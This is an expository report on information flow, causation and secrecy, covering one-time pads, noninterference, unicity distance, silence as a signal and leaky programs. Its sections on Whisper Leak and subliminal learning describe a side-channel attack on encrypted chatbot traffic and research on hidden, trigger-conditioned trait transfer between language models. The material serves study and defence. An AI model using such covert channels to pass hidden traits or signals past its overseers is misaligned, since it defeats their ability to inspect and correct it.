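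In their other example, Yₜ = Xₜ₋₁ ⊕ Yₜ₋₁, so each ciphertext bit serves as the key for the next message bit. The transfer entropy from X to Y is now 1 bit, which they call an overestimate of the flow, for the same reason. But an eavesdropper who has recorded the ciphertext does learn 1 bit from each new ciphertext bit, because she can add it to the previous one and read off the message bit. In the first example she sees only Z and learns nothing, and the transfer entropy is zero. Transfer entropy matches what she learns in both cases because mutual information is symmetric. Whatever its faults as a measure of causal flow, the transfer entropy from X to Y is also how much someone who has watched Y so far learns about X's past from Y's next value.

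*Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018) addresses this difficulty by dividing flow into intrinsic, shared and synergistic kinds. The definition of intrinsic flow comes from cryptography. Intrinsic flow exists when one person who sees X's past and another who sees Y's present could talk in public and agree on a key that stays secret from an eavesdropper who sees the rest of the system's past. The rate at which they could produce this key is hard to calculate, so the paper uses an upper bound, the lowest mutual information between X and Y given any degraded copy of the eavesdropper's data. Shared flow is the ordinary mutual information minus this bound, and synergistic flow is the mutual information given the eavesdropper's full data, minus the same bound.

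For the boxes with the lamp, this method gives one bit of intrinsic flow for the direct wire and one bit of shared flow for the shared switch. In the hidden coin case, the eavesdropper's data is the coin. The mutual information is 0 bits without conditioning on the coin and 1 bit with it, so the whole bit is synergistic. The classification still uses only correlations. If the secret moved the switch and the switch moved the lamp, that bit would also count as shared, even though the secret would be causing the lamp to light.

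### Fine-tuning

Programs that infer causes from data usually rely on the assumption that causally connected variables are correlated. Vilasini and Colbeck (2022), in *A general framework for cyclic and fine-tuned causal models*, call a model fine-tuned if two of its variables are independent even though the causal graph connects them in a way that would normally make them dependent.

A thermostat is an everyday example, in an analogy credited to the economist Milton Friedman. An ideal thermostat keeps a house at the same temperature all year by burning more fuel when it is cold outside. The indoor temperature is therefore uncorrelated with both the weather and the fuel burned, so someone who saw only the records might conclude that heating does nothing. Economists make the same point about policies that stabilize growth. An experiment would quickly correct the mistake about heating, because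 the house would get cold if the fuel were shut off. With a one-time pad, however, no experiment on the message alone would reveal its effect on the ciphertext.

Vilasini and Colbeck's other example is closer to the one-time pad. A general must send one secret bit to an ally through two lieutenants, one of whom is a traitor. The general gives each lieutenant a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two bits match if the secret is 0 and differ if it is 1. The ally recovers the secret by adding the bits modulo 2, but neither lieutenant knows anything about it. Cryptographers call this secret sharing. With more messengers, all but one carry independent coin tosses, and the last carries the sum, modulo 2, of those tosses and the secret. Any group missing even one of the bits learns nothing about the secret.

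Suppose the general tosses a coin, writes the result on the first note, and only then looks at the secret to decide what to write on the second. The secret has no causal influence on the first note, but the second depends on it. There is a causal flow from the secret to the enemy only if the traitor has the second note. The enemy learns equally little from either note and couldn't tell which one it was.

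Causal modelers tend to avoid fine-tuned explanations because a little noise destroys the independence. The set of fine-tuned models also has measure zero, so parameters picked at random would almost never produce one. These are good reasons to doubt that a drug has two effects that happen to cancel exactly, but they hardly apply to the one-time pad, whose designers chose a fair key to get the cancellation.

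Grothus (2022) proves in *Compatibility of Cyclic Causal Structures with Spacetime in General Theories* that interventions are enough to recover a system's full causal structure, even with fine-tuning, if the system has no unobserved variables. An investigator can therefore still uncover the pad's causal structure, but she has to set the key as well as the message.

### Biased and reused keys

The pad's secrecy depends on the key being exactly fair. Suppose each key bit is 1 with probability 0.6. Then the ciphertext bit is 1 with probability 0.6 if the message bit is 0 and 0.4 if it is 1, so the message now has an interventional effect on the ciphertext. If the message bit is fair, an eavesdropper who sees a 1 raises her probability that the message bit is 0 from 0.5 to 0.6. Her uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.971 bits, so the ciphertext leaks about 0.029 bits.

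The leak is small, and for slight biases it shrinks with the square of the bias. At a probability of 0.51 it is about 0.0003 bits. But leaks add up when the sender repeats a message. If the sender encrypts the same message bit 101 times, each time with a fresh key bit that is 1 with probability 0.6, the eavesdropper can guess that the message is whichever value appears less often in the ciphertext, and she will be right about 98 percent of the time.

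Reusing a key does more damage. Cotler and colleagues note that an eavesdropper could then look for patterns across messages. If C₁ = M₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = M₂ ⊕ K, then

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = M₁ ⊕ K ⊕ M₂ ⊕ K = M₁ ⊕ M₂.

The key drops out, and the eavesdropper learns exactly where the two messages differ. Each ciphertext on its own still reveals nothing.

How much she learns from this about the first message depends on what she knows about the second. If M₂ is itself a string of fair random bits, she learns nothing about M₁, because M₂ hides it as well as a key would. If each message is a single bit, with M₁ fair and M₂ equal to 1 nine times in ten, she gains about 0.53 bits of information on M₁. If she already knows M₂, perhaps because it is a routine weather report, she can read M₁ in full.

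### Programs that encrypt

As with the hidden coin, a program that outputs M ⊕ K fails the noninterference test if the key counts as a high-level input, and passes if it counts as the machine's own randomness. Treating the key as randomness gives the answer an eavesdropper would care about, as long as the analyst includes everything the eavesdropper can see. A program that also prints the key fails, since the message affects the pair. A program that uses the same key twice or has a biased key also fails. But most practical ciphers use short keys for long messages, so by Shannon's counting argument their ciphertexts can't have exactly the same distribution for every message. They rely instead on how hard the attacker's calculation would be. Laud (2007) complains that ordinary noninterference is too strong for programs with encryption, while definitions that take computing power into account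 are cumbersome.

Programmers commonly get around the problem by declassifying the result of an encryption, which marks it as something the program may release. But programs also release information for many other reasons, so Askarov, Hedin and Sabelfeld (2008), in *Cryptographically-Masked Flows*, look for a simpler definition that covers safe encryption specifically.

The model uses a possibilistic form of noninterference, which compares sets of possible outputs. Encryption in the model is random, so the same message and key can produce many ciphertexts. A program is secure if, whenever the secrets change, each output possible before the change has a counterpart afterwards that looks the same to the attacker, and vice versa.

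The difficult part is deciding which ciphertexts look the same to an attacker. A definition that treats them all as the same, because she can't read any of them, would miss some leaks. Suppose a program encrypts a value and publishes the result. If a secret bit h is 1, it then encrypts the same value again and publishes the new ciphertext. If h is 0, it publishes the first ciphertext again. The attacker can't read either ciphertext, but she can see whether they are identical and so work out h.

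Askarov and colleagues solve this by using the initial vector, a fresh random number that many real ciphers draw for each encryption and include in the ciphertext. They count two ciphertexts as looking the same only if they have the same length and the same initial vector. For messages of equal length, every ciphertext of one then has exactly one counterpart among the ciphertexts of the other, so ordinary encryption passes. The program with the secret bit fails because it can publish two different initial vectors when h is 1 but never when h is 0.

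They enforced the definition with a type system, a set of rules for checking a program before it runs. The rules treat a secret encrypted with a secret key as public, but if the attacker may have the key, they treat the result as secret. The rules also forbid changing a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret, which excludes the program that leaks h.

A possibilistic test can't detect a biased key, because a bias changes how likely the outputs are without making any of them impossible. The cipher itself has to protect against this. Askarov and colleagues report that Laud proved their definition guarantees security against attackers with limited computing power if the cipher meets three conditions: an attacker can't tell ciphertexts apart even if she can have messages of her choice encrypted, ciphertexts don't reveal which of them share a key, and nobody without the key can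 forge one.

The one-time pad does not fit this model, because Askarov and colleagues assume that decryption with the wrong key fails. Every possible key turns a one-time-pad ciphertext into some message, so the eavesdropper can't rule any message out.

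## What ciphertext reveals to different observers and at later times

The intended recipient of an encrypted message and an eavesdropper receive the same bits. According to Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, they differ only in that the recipient knows which key the sender used, while the eavesdropper knows only how likely each key was. With a one-time pad, the same causal flow therefore lets the recipient read the whole message but gives the eavesdropper no information about its contents.

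Someone without the key may fail to learn the message because the ciphertext fits many messages, and no amount of work will pick out the right one. Or the ciphertext may fit only one message, but finding it takes more work than they can do. Shannon discussed the first case as theoretical secrecy and the second as practical secrecy.

### How much ciphertext determines the message

A short message encrypted with a letter-substitution cipher can have several possible solutions, but as the message gets longer, only one remains. Shannon called the length at which this happens the unicity distance.

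A rough count gives its value for English. The cipher has 26! keys, or about 2⁸⁸·⁴. A string of random letters carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits per letter, but English carries only about 1.5, because so much of it is predictable (a u nearly always follows a q, for instance). The difference of 3.2 bits per letter is the redundancy of English. A random string of N letters is therefore plausible English with probability of about 2⁻³·²ᴺ. Decrypting with a wrong key gives something close to a random string, so the expected number of wrong keys that produce plausible English is about

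2⁸⁸·⁴ · 2⁻³·²ᴺ.

This falls to one when N = 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 27.6 letters, the figure given by Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*.

Shannon's own figure was about 27. He used a graph that allowed for the fact that a short message doesn't contain every letter and so doesn't use the whole key. The figure agreed with experience, since 30 letters nearly always had only one solution, while with 20 it was usually easy to find several. The simple formula is less accurate for very short messages. For a cipher that shifts every letter the same number of places, it gives 1.5 letters, but in Shannon's example the solution became unique only at the fifth letter.

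The unicity distance depends on the message as well as the cipher. Shannon estimated that deleting the vowels before encrypting would make the distance three or four times longer. If the letters of the message are random, no amount of ciphertext reveals the key.

For a modern cipher with a 128-bit key, the unicity distance for English plaintext is only 128 / 3.2 = 40 letters. But someone testing a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

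### Observers who can't do the calculation

The usual standard for modern ciphers is semantic security. It means roughly that anything an efficient algorithm can compute about a message from the ciphertext, an efficient algorithm could also compute without the ciphertext (Pucella, *Knowledge and Security*, 2013). If an eavesdropper is 90 percent sure that a message is an order to attack before she sees the ciphertext, no calculation she can feasibly do with it will make her noticeably more or less sure. Semantic security is Shannon's perfect secrecy relaxed for observers with limited computing power.

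A weaker standard than semantic security requires only that nobody without the key can feasibly recover the whole message. A cipher could meet that standard and still reveal whether the message begins with "attack". Semantic security also excludes any public-key cipher that always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, so an eavesdropper who expected either "attack" or "retreat" could encrypt both and see which result matched the ciphertext.

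The possible-worlds definition of knowledge gives the wrong answer for these ciphers because it doesn't account for how long a calculation takes. Suppose an observer sees the number 8,633. Its prime factors are 89 and 97 in every run, so by this definition she knows them, even if she has no idea how to find them. In the public-key cipher RSA, the public key includes the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long, and anyone who finds those primes can decrypt the messages. The definition therefore implies that everyone who has seen the public key and the ciphertext knows the message.

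Probabilities don't solve the problem, because standard probability theory also assigns probability 1 to every logical consequence of what she has seen. Mutual information has the same defect. Pucella concludes that possible-worlds definitions work well for separating the possible from the impossible, but not the easy from the difficult.

*Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* (Halpern and Pucella, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. An agent implicitly knows whatever follows from what she has seen, and explicitly knows only what her algorithm can compute. Different algorithms model different attackers. The Dolev-Yao attacker, the standard one in protocol analysis, can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys she already has, but can't break a cipher. Other attackers might also guess keys or factor large numbers.

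A Dolev-Yao attacker can also be too weak. In Halpern and Pucella's Duck-Duck-Goose protocol, an agent sends the bits of its own key one at a time. Anyone who understands the protocol can put the key together, but a Dolev-Yao attacker can't, because her algorithm only composes and decrypts messages. Their approach lets an analyst give her an algorithm that does check for keys sent this way.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines time-bounded entropy for observers with limited computing time. This entropy is the number of bits needed to specify the data once you have the model given by the program that best compresses them within a fixed running time. If a good cipher stretches a 128-bit key into a million random-looking bits, their ordinary entropy is at most 128 bits, but their time-bounded entropy is close to a million.

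The table shows what different observers can learn about an English message, apart from its length.

| Ciphertext | With the key | Without the key, unlimited computing | Without the key, limited computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time pad | everything | nothing | nothing |
| Letter substitution, 15 letters | everything | a list of candidates | some of the candidates |
| Letter substitution, 50 letters | everything | usually everything | usually everything, with some work |
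| Modern cipher, short key, long message | everything | everything | nothing useful |

### Reading ciphertext years later

An observer who lacks only the computing power to read a ciphertext may acquire it later. In 1809 one of Napoleon's generals received a letter in cipher, two dozen lines long, about the positions of French and allied troops. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) reports that Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity firm, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to break the cipher in six hours. The model worked from a blurry scan of a 1969 French Army journal, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), so the ciphertext had been in print for 57 years. The ciphertext was the same in 2026, but reading it took much less work. Breaking the cipher by hand could have taken weeks, and Church said that historians had more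 important problems to solve.

If the letter was long enough to have only one solution, the possible-worlds definition implies that readers of the journal already knew the troop positions in 1969. It seems more sensible to say that people learned them in 2026.

Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October 2026 that people had used AI to solve most of them since mid-September. He expects some of the rest to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data. Any that are shorter than their unicity distance may never have a solution anyone can trust, however capable AI becomes. Shannon advised trusting a claimed solution to an old cipher if the text is much longer than the unicity distance, and being very suspicious of it if the text is about as long or shorter.

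Many secrets stay sensitive for decades. An eavesdropper can record encrypted internet traffic now and keep it until she can read it, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". A browser and a website typically use public-key methods to agree on a key for the session, then encrypt the data with a faster cipher. A large enough quantum computer could break the older public-key methods, and anyone who had stored the whole exchange could then work out the session key and read the data. Newer methods that resist quantum computers protect future traffic but can't protect existing recordings. If a recorded medical file has to stay private for fifty years and such a computer arrives in twenty, the patient loses thirty years of privacy.

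Waiting doesn't help an eavesdropper against a one-time pad unless a copy of the key turns up. A stolen key can also decrypt old recordings of messages encrypted with other ciphers. Pucella explains that this is one reason many systems create a new key for every session.

### The size and timing of encrypted traffic

Ciphers usually reveal roughly how long a message is, and the standard definition of semantic security allows this. The length of a single email may be harmless. But chatbots usually send their answers in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and encryption adds a constant number of bytes to each transmission. An eavesdropper can therefore see a long sequence of sizes and the time between transmissions.

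In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the sizes and timing of encrypted packets are enough to identify what a user asked about. They chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed in with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers to recognize the topic from these recordings and tested them on 20 versions of the question held back from training.

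A classifier's precision is the share of the conversations it flags that are about the topic, and its recall is the share of conversations about the topic that it flags. McDonald and Bar Or combined the two into one score, on which a perfect classifier gets 100 percent and a random one about 50. The best classifier scored at least 97 percent on 17 of the 28 models and 71 percent on the most resistant one. For most models, packet sizes alone were enough to identify the topic.

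A real eavesdropper would have to search through far more irrelevant traffic. McDonald and Bar Or estimated the results for a topic that came up once in every 10,000 conversations. For 17 models, they estimated that a classifier that caught a fifth of the relevant conversations would raise no false alarms. For four of those models, estimated precision fell from 100 percent to 10.5 percent when the classifier had to catch half. These estimates are extrapolated from a fairly small test. A single false alarm among about 2,300 irrelevant conversations would account for a fall of that size, so the perfect scores may be partly due to luck.

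An eavesdropper can learn the topic of a question without breaking the cipher, because the topic affects the wording of the answer, which affects the packet sizes, and encryption doesn't hide those. The topic therefore has an interventional effect on what she sees. But without recordings from the same model to train on, she would see the same packets and probably learn little.

Providers can reduce the leak by adding random padding to each packet, and OpenAI and Microsoft now do. On one model this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent, and McDonald and Bar Or think current attacks are probably no longer practical at that level. On another model, sending five tokens at a time or adding fake packets lowered the score by similar amounts. Sending packets of a fixed size at a fixed rate would protect users much better, but it would use more bandwidth and slow the chatbot.

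### Numbers that change one model and not another

Even an unencrypted message can affect recipients differently. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which one language model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output has no apparent connection to the trait.

The experiment uses a "teacher" and a "student" that start as copies of the same model. Researchers instruct the teacher that it loves owls, for example, and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the replies that consist entirely of numbers in the right format. The student trains only on these replies, without seeing the instruction, and the researchers then ask it to name its favorite animal. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher given no such instruction.

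*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) replicated the effect for animals and extended it to politicians, using 10,000 number sequences for each trait. In Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers, while the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in about 78 percent. However, some students became less likely to name their teacher's animal, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

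Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to tell the teacher's number sequences from the control sequences, and it scored 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Even a very slight difference could add up over 10,000 sequences, though, as it did for the sender who kept encrypting the same bit with biased keys. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that part of the signal can be in how often each number appears. They replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. Between 40 and 92 percent of the effect remained in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent remained in OLMo models.

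Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Their mathematical explanation is that when teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found no transfer when they trained Qwen models on numbers from OLMo models and vice versa. For example, a Qwen student named cats 1.2 percent of the time after training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher, compared with 2.0 percent before.

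Tang and colleagues have since shown that transfer can occur between different models but is usually very weak. They compared Pythia models that differed in starting weights, the order of their original training data, or both. The gains below are increases in the probability of naming the target animal, only for students that outscored every control.

| Teacher and student | Students that outscored every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
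|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The training method also matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to LoRA, a training method that restricts how a model's weights can change, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights freely. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast between students trained on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student trained with the most restrictive form of LoRA named cats 87 percent of the time, and one trained without restrictions named them 3 percent of the time. But "artifact" is too strong a word, because Feng, Springer and colleagues found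 that unrestricted training can also transfer the preference, given far more data, and Tang and colleagues also observed transfer without LoRA.

If the teacher's instruction is the secret, it causally affects the numbers, but a person who reads them learns practically nothing about it. It is less clear whether the student learns the secret, since it acquires a preference but not necessarily any belief about the teacher. A person who suspected a hidden preference could train her own copy of the original model on the numbers and ask it for its favorite animal. The copy would work somewhat like a decryption key, except that a related model sometimes works a little, whereas a slightly wrong key is normally useless.

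She would also have to ask in the right way. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, and began every training example with an instruction identifying the student as ChatGPT. When asked about its favorite animal with the same instruction in place, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers. The figure was 13.0 percent without any instruction, close to the 8.9 percent for a model without this training, and 0.9 percent with an instruction identifying the student as Qwen.

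## Learning from silence and absence

Someone can receive an encrypted message and learn nothing from it, or learn a fact because no message arrived. Parents who tell a child to phone if the bus is late can infer from the lack of a call that the bus was on time. This kind of learning requires a deadline, because until then a message could still arrive. Whether it counts as learning without causal flow depends on what counts as a cause.

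### Systems without deadlines

In computer science, a "process" is a running program with its own memory that can affect other programs only by sending them messages. In an asynchronous system, processes share no clock and a message can take any length of time to arrive. Chandy and Misra (1985), in *How processes learn*, define knowledge in such a system with possible worlds, as Halpern and O'Neill do, and prove that a process can't learn about the state of other processes without receiving a message.

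To see the idea behind the proof, suppose process p doesn't know that q's switch is on. Then in some run that p can't distinguish from the actual one, the switch is off. Until p receives another message, everything it does, including sending messages, depends only on its own history, so it could do the same in the other run. It therefore still can't tell the two runs apart, and still doesn't know that the switch is on.

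The message need not come directly from q, since other processes can relay the information. The general theorem covers knowledge about knowledge. If q doesn't know a fact, and p later knows that q knows it, then a chain of messages must have led from q to p in the meantime. The converse fails because p may learn nothing from such a chain. Ben-Zvi (2011), in *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems*, adds that an event at the start of a chain is only a potential cause of an event at the end, because the later event might have happened anyway.

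Silence is uninformative in an asynchronous system because the other process may have crashed, may be slow, or may have sent a message that is still on its way. Chandy and Misra prove that without time limits no process can ever determine that another has failed.

### Null messages

Clocks and delivery deadlines make silence informative. In *Using Time Instead of Timeout for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, Lamport (1984) explains how a process can convey information without sending a message. Suppose every message arrives within δ seconds and any two clocks differ by at most ε seconds. The sender and the recipient agree that when the sender's clock reads T, the sender will either send a message or do nothing. The recipient waits until its own clock reads T + δ + ε. If no message has arrived by then, none was sent, and the recipient can treat the silence as a message with an agreed meaning,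 called a null message.

With clocks that tick every nanosecond, a process can send a billion messages a second in this way, nearly all of them null. Lamport later recalled being fascinated by the idea of communicating "zillions of bits of information by not sending messages". But a billion null messages usually carry far fewer than a billion bits. If a process sends identical signals at unpredictable moments, about once a second on average, the whole pattern of signals and silences carries at most about 31 bits a second, because nearly every silence was almost certain in advance.

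Even so, researchers who calculate how much communication a task needs have to allow for silence. *Multivalued Consensus* (2026), which studies how parties agree on a value, proves most of its lower bounds on communication only for inputs above a certain length. With shorter inputs, the parties could avoid too much of the communication by using silence to encode information.

In *Null Messages, Information and Coordination*, Nataf, Goren and Moses (2022) count a silence as a null message only if the sender would have sent a message over the same channel at the same time in some other run of the protocol (the rules for who sends what and when). This definition lets them prove a version of Chandy and Misra's theorem for systems with clocks. In this version, one process can learn another's initial value only if a chain of messages, each actual or null, connects them.

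### Senders that can fail

In *Silence*, Goren and Moses (2018) give three rules for what a process can infer when it receives no message. They divide time into rounds, and any message sent in a round arrives by the end of it.

The simplest rule is for a reliable sender. Suppose that process j always sends process i a message in a certain round unless j knows that some fact φ is true. If i receives nothing from j in that round, then i knows φ. The proof is as follows:

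1. Consider any run that i can't distinguish from the actual one at the end of the round.
2. In that run, i also received nothing from j, since otherwise i could tell the two runs apart.
3. Delivery is reliable, so j sent nothing.
4. Since j follows the protocol and would have sent a message if it hadn't known φ, it knew φ.
5. Whatever a process knows is true, so φ is true in that run.
6. The same reasoning applies to every run that i considers possible, so i knows φ.

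If j can crash, i can infer from j's silence only that φ is true or that j has failed. That is sometimes enough, as when several databases vote on whether to carry out a transaction. The usual rules let them abort it if any of them votes no or fails, so a database can vote no by staying silent, and the others can abort even if the silence was due to a crash.

The remaining rule allows i to learn φ for certain even though any single sender might have crashed. Suppose that at most f processes can fail, and that each of f + 1 processes would send i a message unless it knew φ. At least one of them is still working, so if i hears from none of them, that process must have stayed silent because it knew φ. Goren and Moses call such a group a silent choir.

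A choir can speed up the database vote. Suppose there are ten databases, of which up to three can crash, and all ten vote yes. In the first round, nine of them send their votes to the tenth. In the second, the tenth tells three others that the vote was unanimous. These four databases are the choir, and each would send everyone an error message in the third round if it hadn't learned that the vote was unanimous. When no database hears anything in the third round, they all carry out the transaction. This takes 12 messages and three rounds. The best earlier protocol with 12 messages took 16 rounds, and a protocol that didn't use silence would need at least 18 messages.

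Goren and Moses also prove that learning from silence requires a choir. Suppose nothing fails and no chain of actual messages leads from j to i. Then i can learn j's initial value only if chains of actual messages from j have already reached at least f + 1 processes, counting j itself. If only f processes had the value, it might have been different and all f might have crashed before passing it on to any other process.

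But a group of f + 1 silent processes isn't always enough. Nataf and colleagues compare two protocols for a source s, a relay p and a destination d, at most one of which can crash. In both protocols, s tells p whether its value is 0 or 1, and p then sends d a message unless it has heard that the value is 1. In the second protocol, s also sends d a message directly if the value is 0.

When the value is 1 and nothing fails, s sends p the same message under both protocols, and no other messages are sent. Under the first, d can't be sure of the value, because it might be 0 and p might have crashed. Under the second, d should have received two messages if the value were 0, and one crash can't explain why neither arrived, so d knows that the value is 1. d's knowledge differs even though the messages are identical, because it also depends on which messages the others would have sent if the value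 had been 0.

In *Brief Announcement*, Goren and Moses study failures in which a process may do anything, including send false messages, rather than just crash. They find that a round of silence can still give every process information about all the working ones.

### Informing a process for $2 instead of $1,001

Silence can lower the cost of the usual case while raising the cost of rare ones. In an example from Nataf and colleagues, a source s has a value that is nearly always 1 and occasionally 0. The source can reach a destination d only through the relays p₁, p₂ and p₃. A message from s to a relay costs $1, and a message from a relay to d, which may be across an ocean, costs $1,000. Up to two processes can crash. An ordinary chain of messages through one relay would cost $1,001.

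Their protocol works like this:

| Process | Value is 1, no crashes | Value is 0, no crashes |
|---|---|---|
| s | sends the value to p₂ and p₃, nothing to p₁ | sends the value to all three relays |
| p₁ | hears nothing, so stays silent | hears from s, so sends d a message |
| p₂ and p₃ | hear that the value is 1, so stay silent | do not hear that it is 1, so send d a message |
| Total cost | $2 | $3,003 |

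When d hears nothing, it can conclude that the value is 1. If the value were 0, p₂ and p₃ could not have heard that it was 1, so each would have sent d a message unless it had crashed. The relay p₁ would also have sent one, unless it had crashed or s had crashed before reaching it. So d would hear nothing only if p₂, p₃ and either p₁ or s all crashed, but at most two processes can crash.

The source s couldn't save another dollar by writing only to p₃. If the value were 0 and s crashed before sending anything, p₁ and p₂ would stay silent, just as they would if the value were 1. If p₃ also crashed, d would receive no message, even though only two processes had failed.

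Suppose that for every 100 ordinary runs, there are two in which the value is 0 or something fails. The protocol then costs at most $6,206 for all 102 runs, compared with $102,102 for a protocol that always uses an actual chain.

### The dog that doesn't bark

Outside engineered systems, silence rarely proves anything, but it can still change an observer's probabilities. Suppose a dog barks at 90 percent of strangers and never at friends. Someone upstairs knows that a visitor has come in, and thinks the visitor is equally likely to be a stranger or a friend. She hears no bark. By Bayes' rule,

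P(stranger | silence) = (1/2 · 1/10) / (1/2 · 1/10 + 1/2 · 1) = 1/11.

She can't rule out a stranger, so she has learned nothing in the strict sense. But her probability for a stranger has fallen from 1/2 to 1/11, and her uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.44.

If the dog is out half the time, its silence is weaker evidence, and her probability that a stranger came falls only to 11/31, or about 0.35. Silence from two dogs that are always home and bark independently of each other would lower it to 1/101, since it is unlikely that both would miss a stranger.

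Anyone who could learn from a bark must also learn from its absence. With one dog that is always home, she hears a bark 45 percent of the time and becomes certain that there is a stranger. The other 55 percent of the time she hears nothing, and her probability that there is a stranger falls to 1/11. The average of her new probabilities is 0.45 · 1 + 0.55 · 1/11 = 1/2, which is the probability she started with, so if a bark raises her probability, silence has to lower it. Nobody can therefore design a signal that informs her when it comes and leaves her probabilities unchanged when it doesn't, unless she is unaware that it could have come.

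### Two accounts of causation

When the dog stays quiet, nothing travels from it to the listener, so the listener may seem to learn from the silence without any causal flow. Philosophers disagree about whether an absence can be a cause, and their theories fall roughly into two groups.

According to difference-making accounts, a cause is something without which the effect would have been different. David Lewis's counterfactual theory is the best-known example, and Pearl's structural causal models are another. According to transmission accounts, such as those of Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe, a cause must be connected to its effect by a physical process that carries something like energy or momentum. A null message is a cause on difference-making accounts but not on transmission accounts.

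Transmission accounts have some intuitive appeal because difference-making accounts seem to allow too many causes. A neighbor's plants that die while she is away would have survived if the King of England had watered them, but few people would say he killed them. Nataf and colleagues avoid a similar problem by counting a silence only if the protocol could have produced a message on that channel at that time.

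Many ordinary causes transmit nothing to their effects. In Jonathan Schaffer's example, pulling a gun's trigger only removes a catch that was holding back a spring. The spring and the gunpowder supply the energy that fires the bullet, but it would be odd to deny that pulling the trigger caused the shot.

Transmission accounts give particularly awkward results for secrets. Suppose a sender sends a message if a secret bit is 0 and does nothing if it is 1. The recipient learns the bit either way, but on a transmission account the bit leaks only if it is 0. If the sender reversed the code, the bit would leak only if it were 1. A rule against transmitting secrets would therefore be easy to evade, whereas a difference-making test gives the same answer for both codes.

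This report defines causal flow as difference-making, and the observation includes the fact that nothing arrived. Silence is therefore a case of flow with learning, like the direct wire. It would be a case of learning without flow only if flow required transmission.

The possibility that the sender has failed complicates this. Suppose a friend comes in while the dog is at the vet, but the listener believes the dog is home. Hearing nothing, she lowers her probability that the visitor is a stranger to 1/11, although she would have heard nothing even if a stranger had come. Structural dependence still holds for the system as a whole, because who the visitor is would affect what she hears if the dog were home. But on this occasion, the silence that moved her closer to the truth didn't depend on who the visitor was.

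### Programs that leak by doing nothing

Tools that check programs for leaks face a similar choice. Let h be a secret that is either true or false, and l a variable that anyone can read. The instruction l := h copies the secret into l. The course slides *Information Flow* (Hook, 2007) show how to get the same result without copying anything from h:

l := true; if not h then l := false

Suppose a variable l starts as true, and a program changes it to false if a secret variable h is false and otherwise leaves it alone. Someone who finds that l is still true can infer that h is true from an assignment that didn't happen. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow.

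*Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) describes a check that compilers can run to verify that a program's public results don't depend on its confidential inputs. This requirement, like noninterference, is a difference-making standard. A simpler method, taint tracking, labels secret data and follows the labels as the program copies and combines the data. *We are Family* (Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld) explains that taint tracking follows only the flow of data, while full information-flow control also tracks which instructions run. Taint tracking is much like a transmission account, and it would miss the leak in Hook's program.

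Austin and Flanagan point out in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* that an obvious repair, labeling l as secret whenever the program changes it in a branch that depends on h, protects only one of the two possible values. In Hook's program, l gets the secret label if h is false, but if h is true, the branch leaves l unchanged, so l keeps its public label even though its value reveals the secret.

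An earlier solution was to stop a program whenever it tries to change a public variable in a branch that depends on a secret. This prevents l from being mislabeled, but here the program stops early only if h is false. Anyone who knows how long the program normally takes could work out h from the lack of a result.

Another of Hook's examples leaks through running time:

l := false; while h do l := true

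Suppose a program ends immediately if h is false and loops forever if h is true, and an observer can see only whether it has finished. If it has, she knows that h is false. But if she doesn't know how fast the computer is, she can never be sure that h is true, because the program might be about to finish. She is in the same position as a process waiting for a message in an asynchronous system.

### Knowing what another clock shows

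When a process learns the source's value with certainty from silence, the silence must depend on that value in that particular run. Suppose process d hears nothing and knows that the value is 1. Then every run in which the value is 0 must look different to d. One of those runs has the same crashes as the actual run, so changing only the value would have changed what d observed. Nataf and colleagues use this comparison in proving their theorem about message chains.

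The argument assumes that the secret could have been different while everything else stayed the same. Ben-Zvi gives an example in which that isn't so. If two people's watches always agree, one of them can look at her own watch at 4 p.m. and learn that the other watch now shows 4 p.m. too, which she didn't know at 3:59. But moving the hands of the other watch wouldn't change what hers shows. She has learned something about the other watch without any information flowing from it, on either account of causation. The watches agree because of how their owners set them, which is a common cause.

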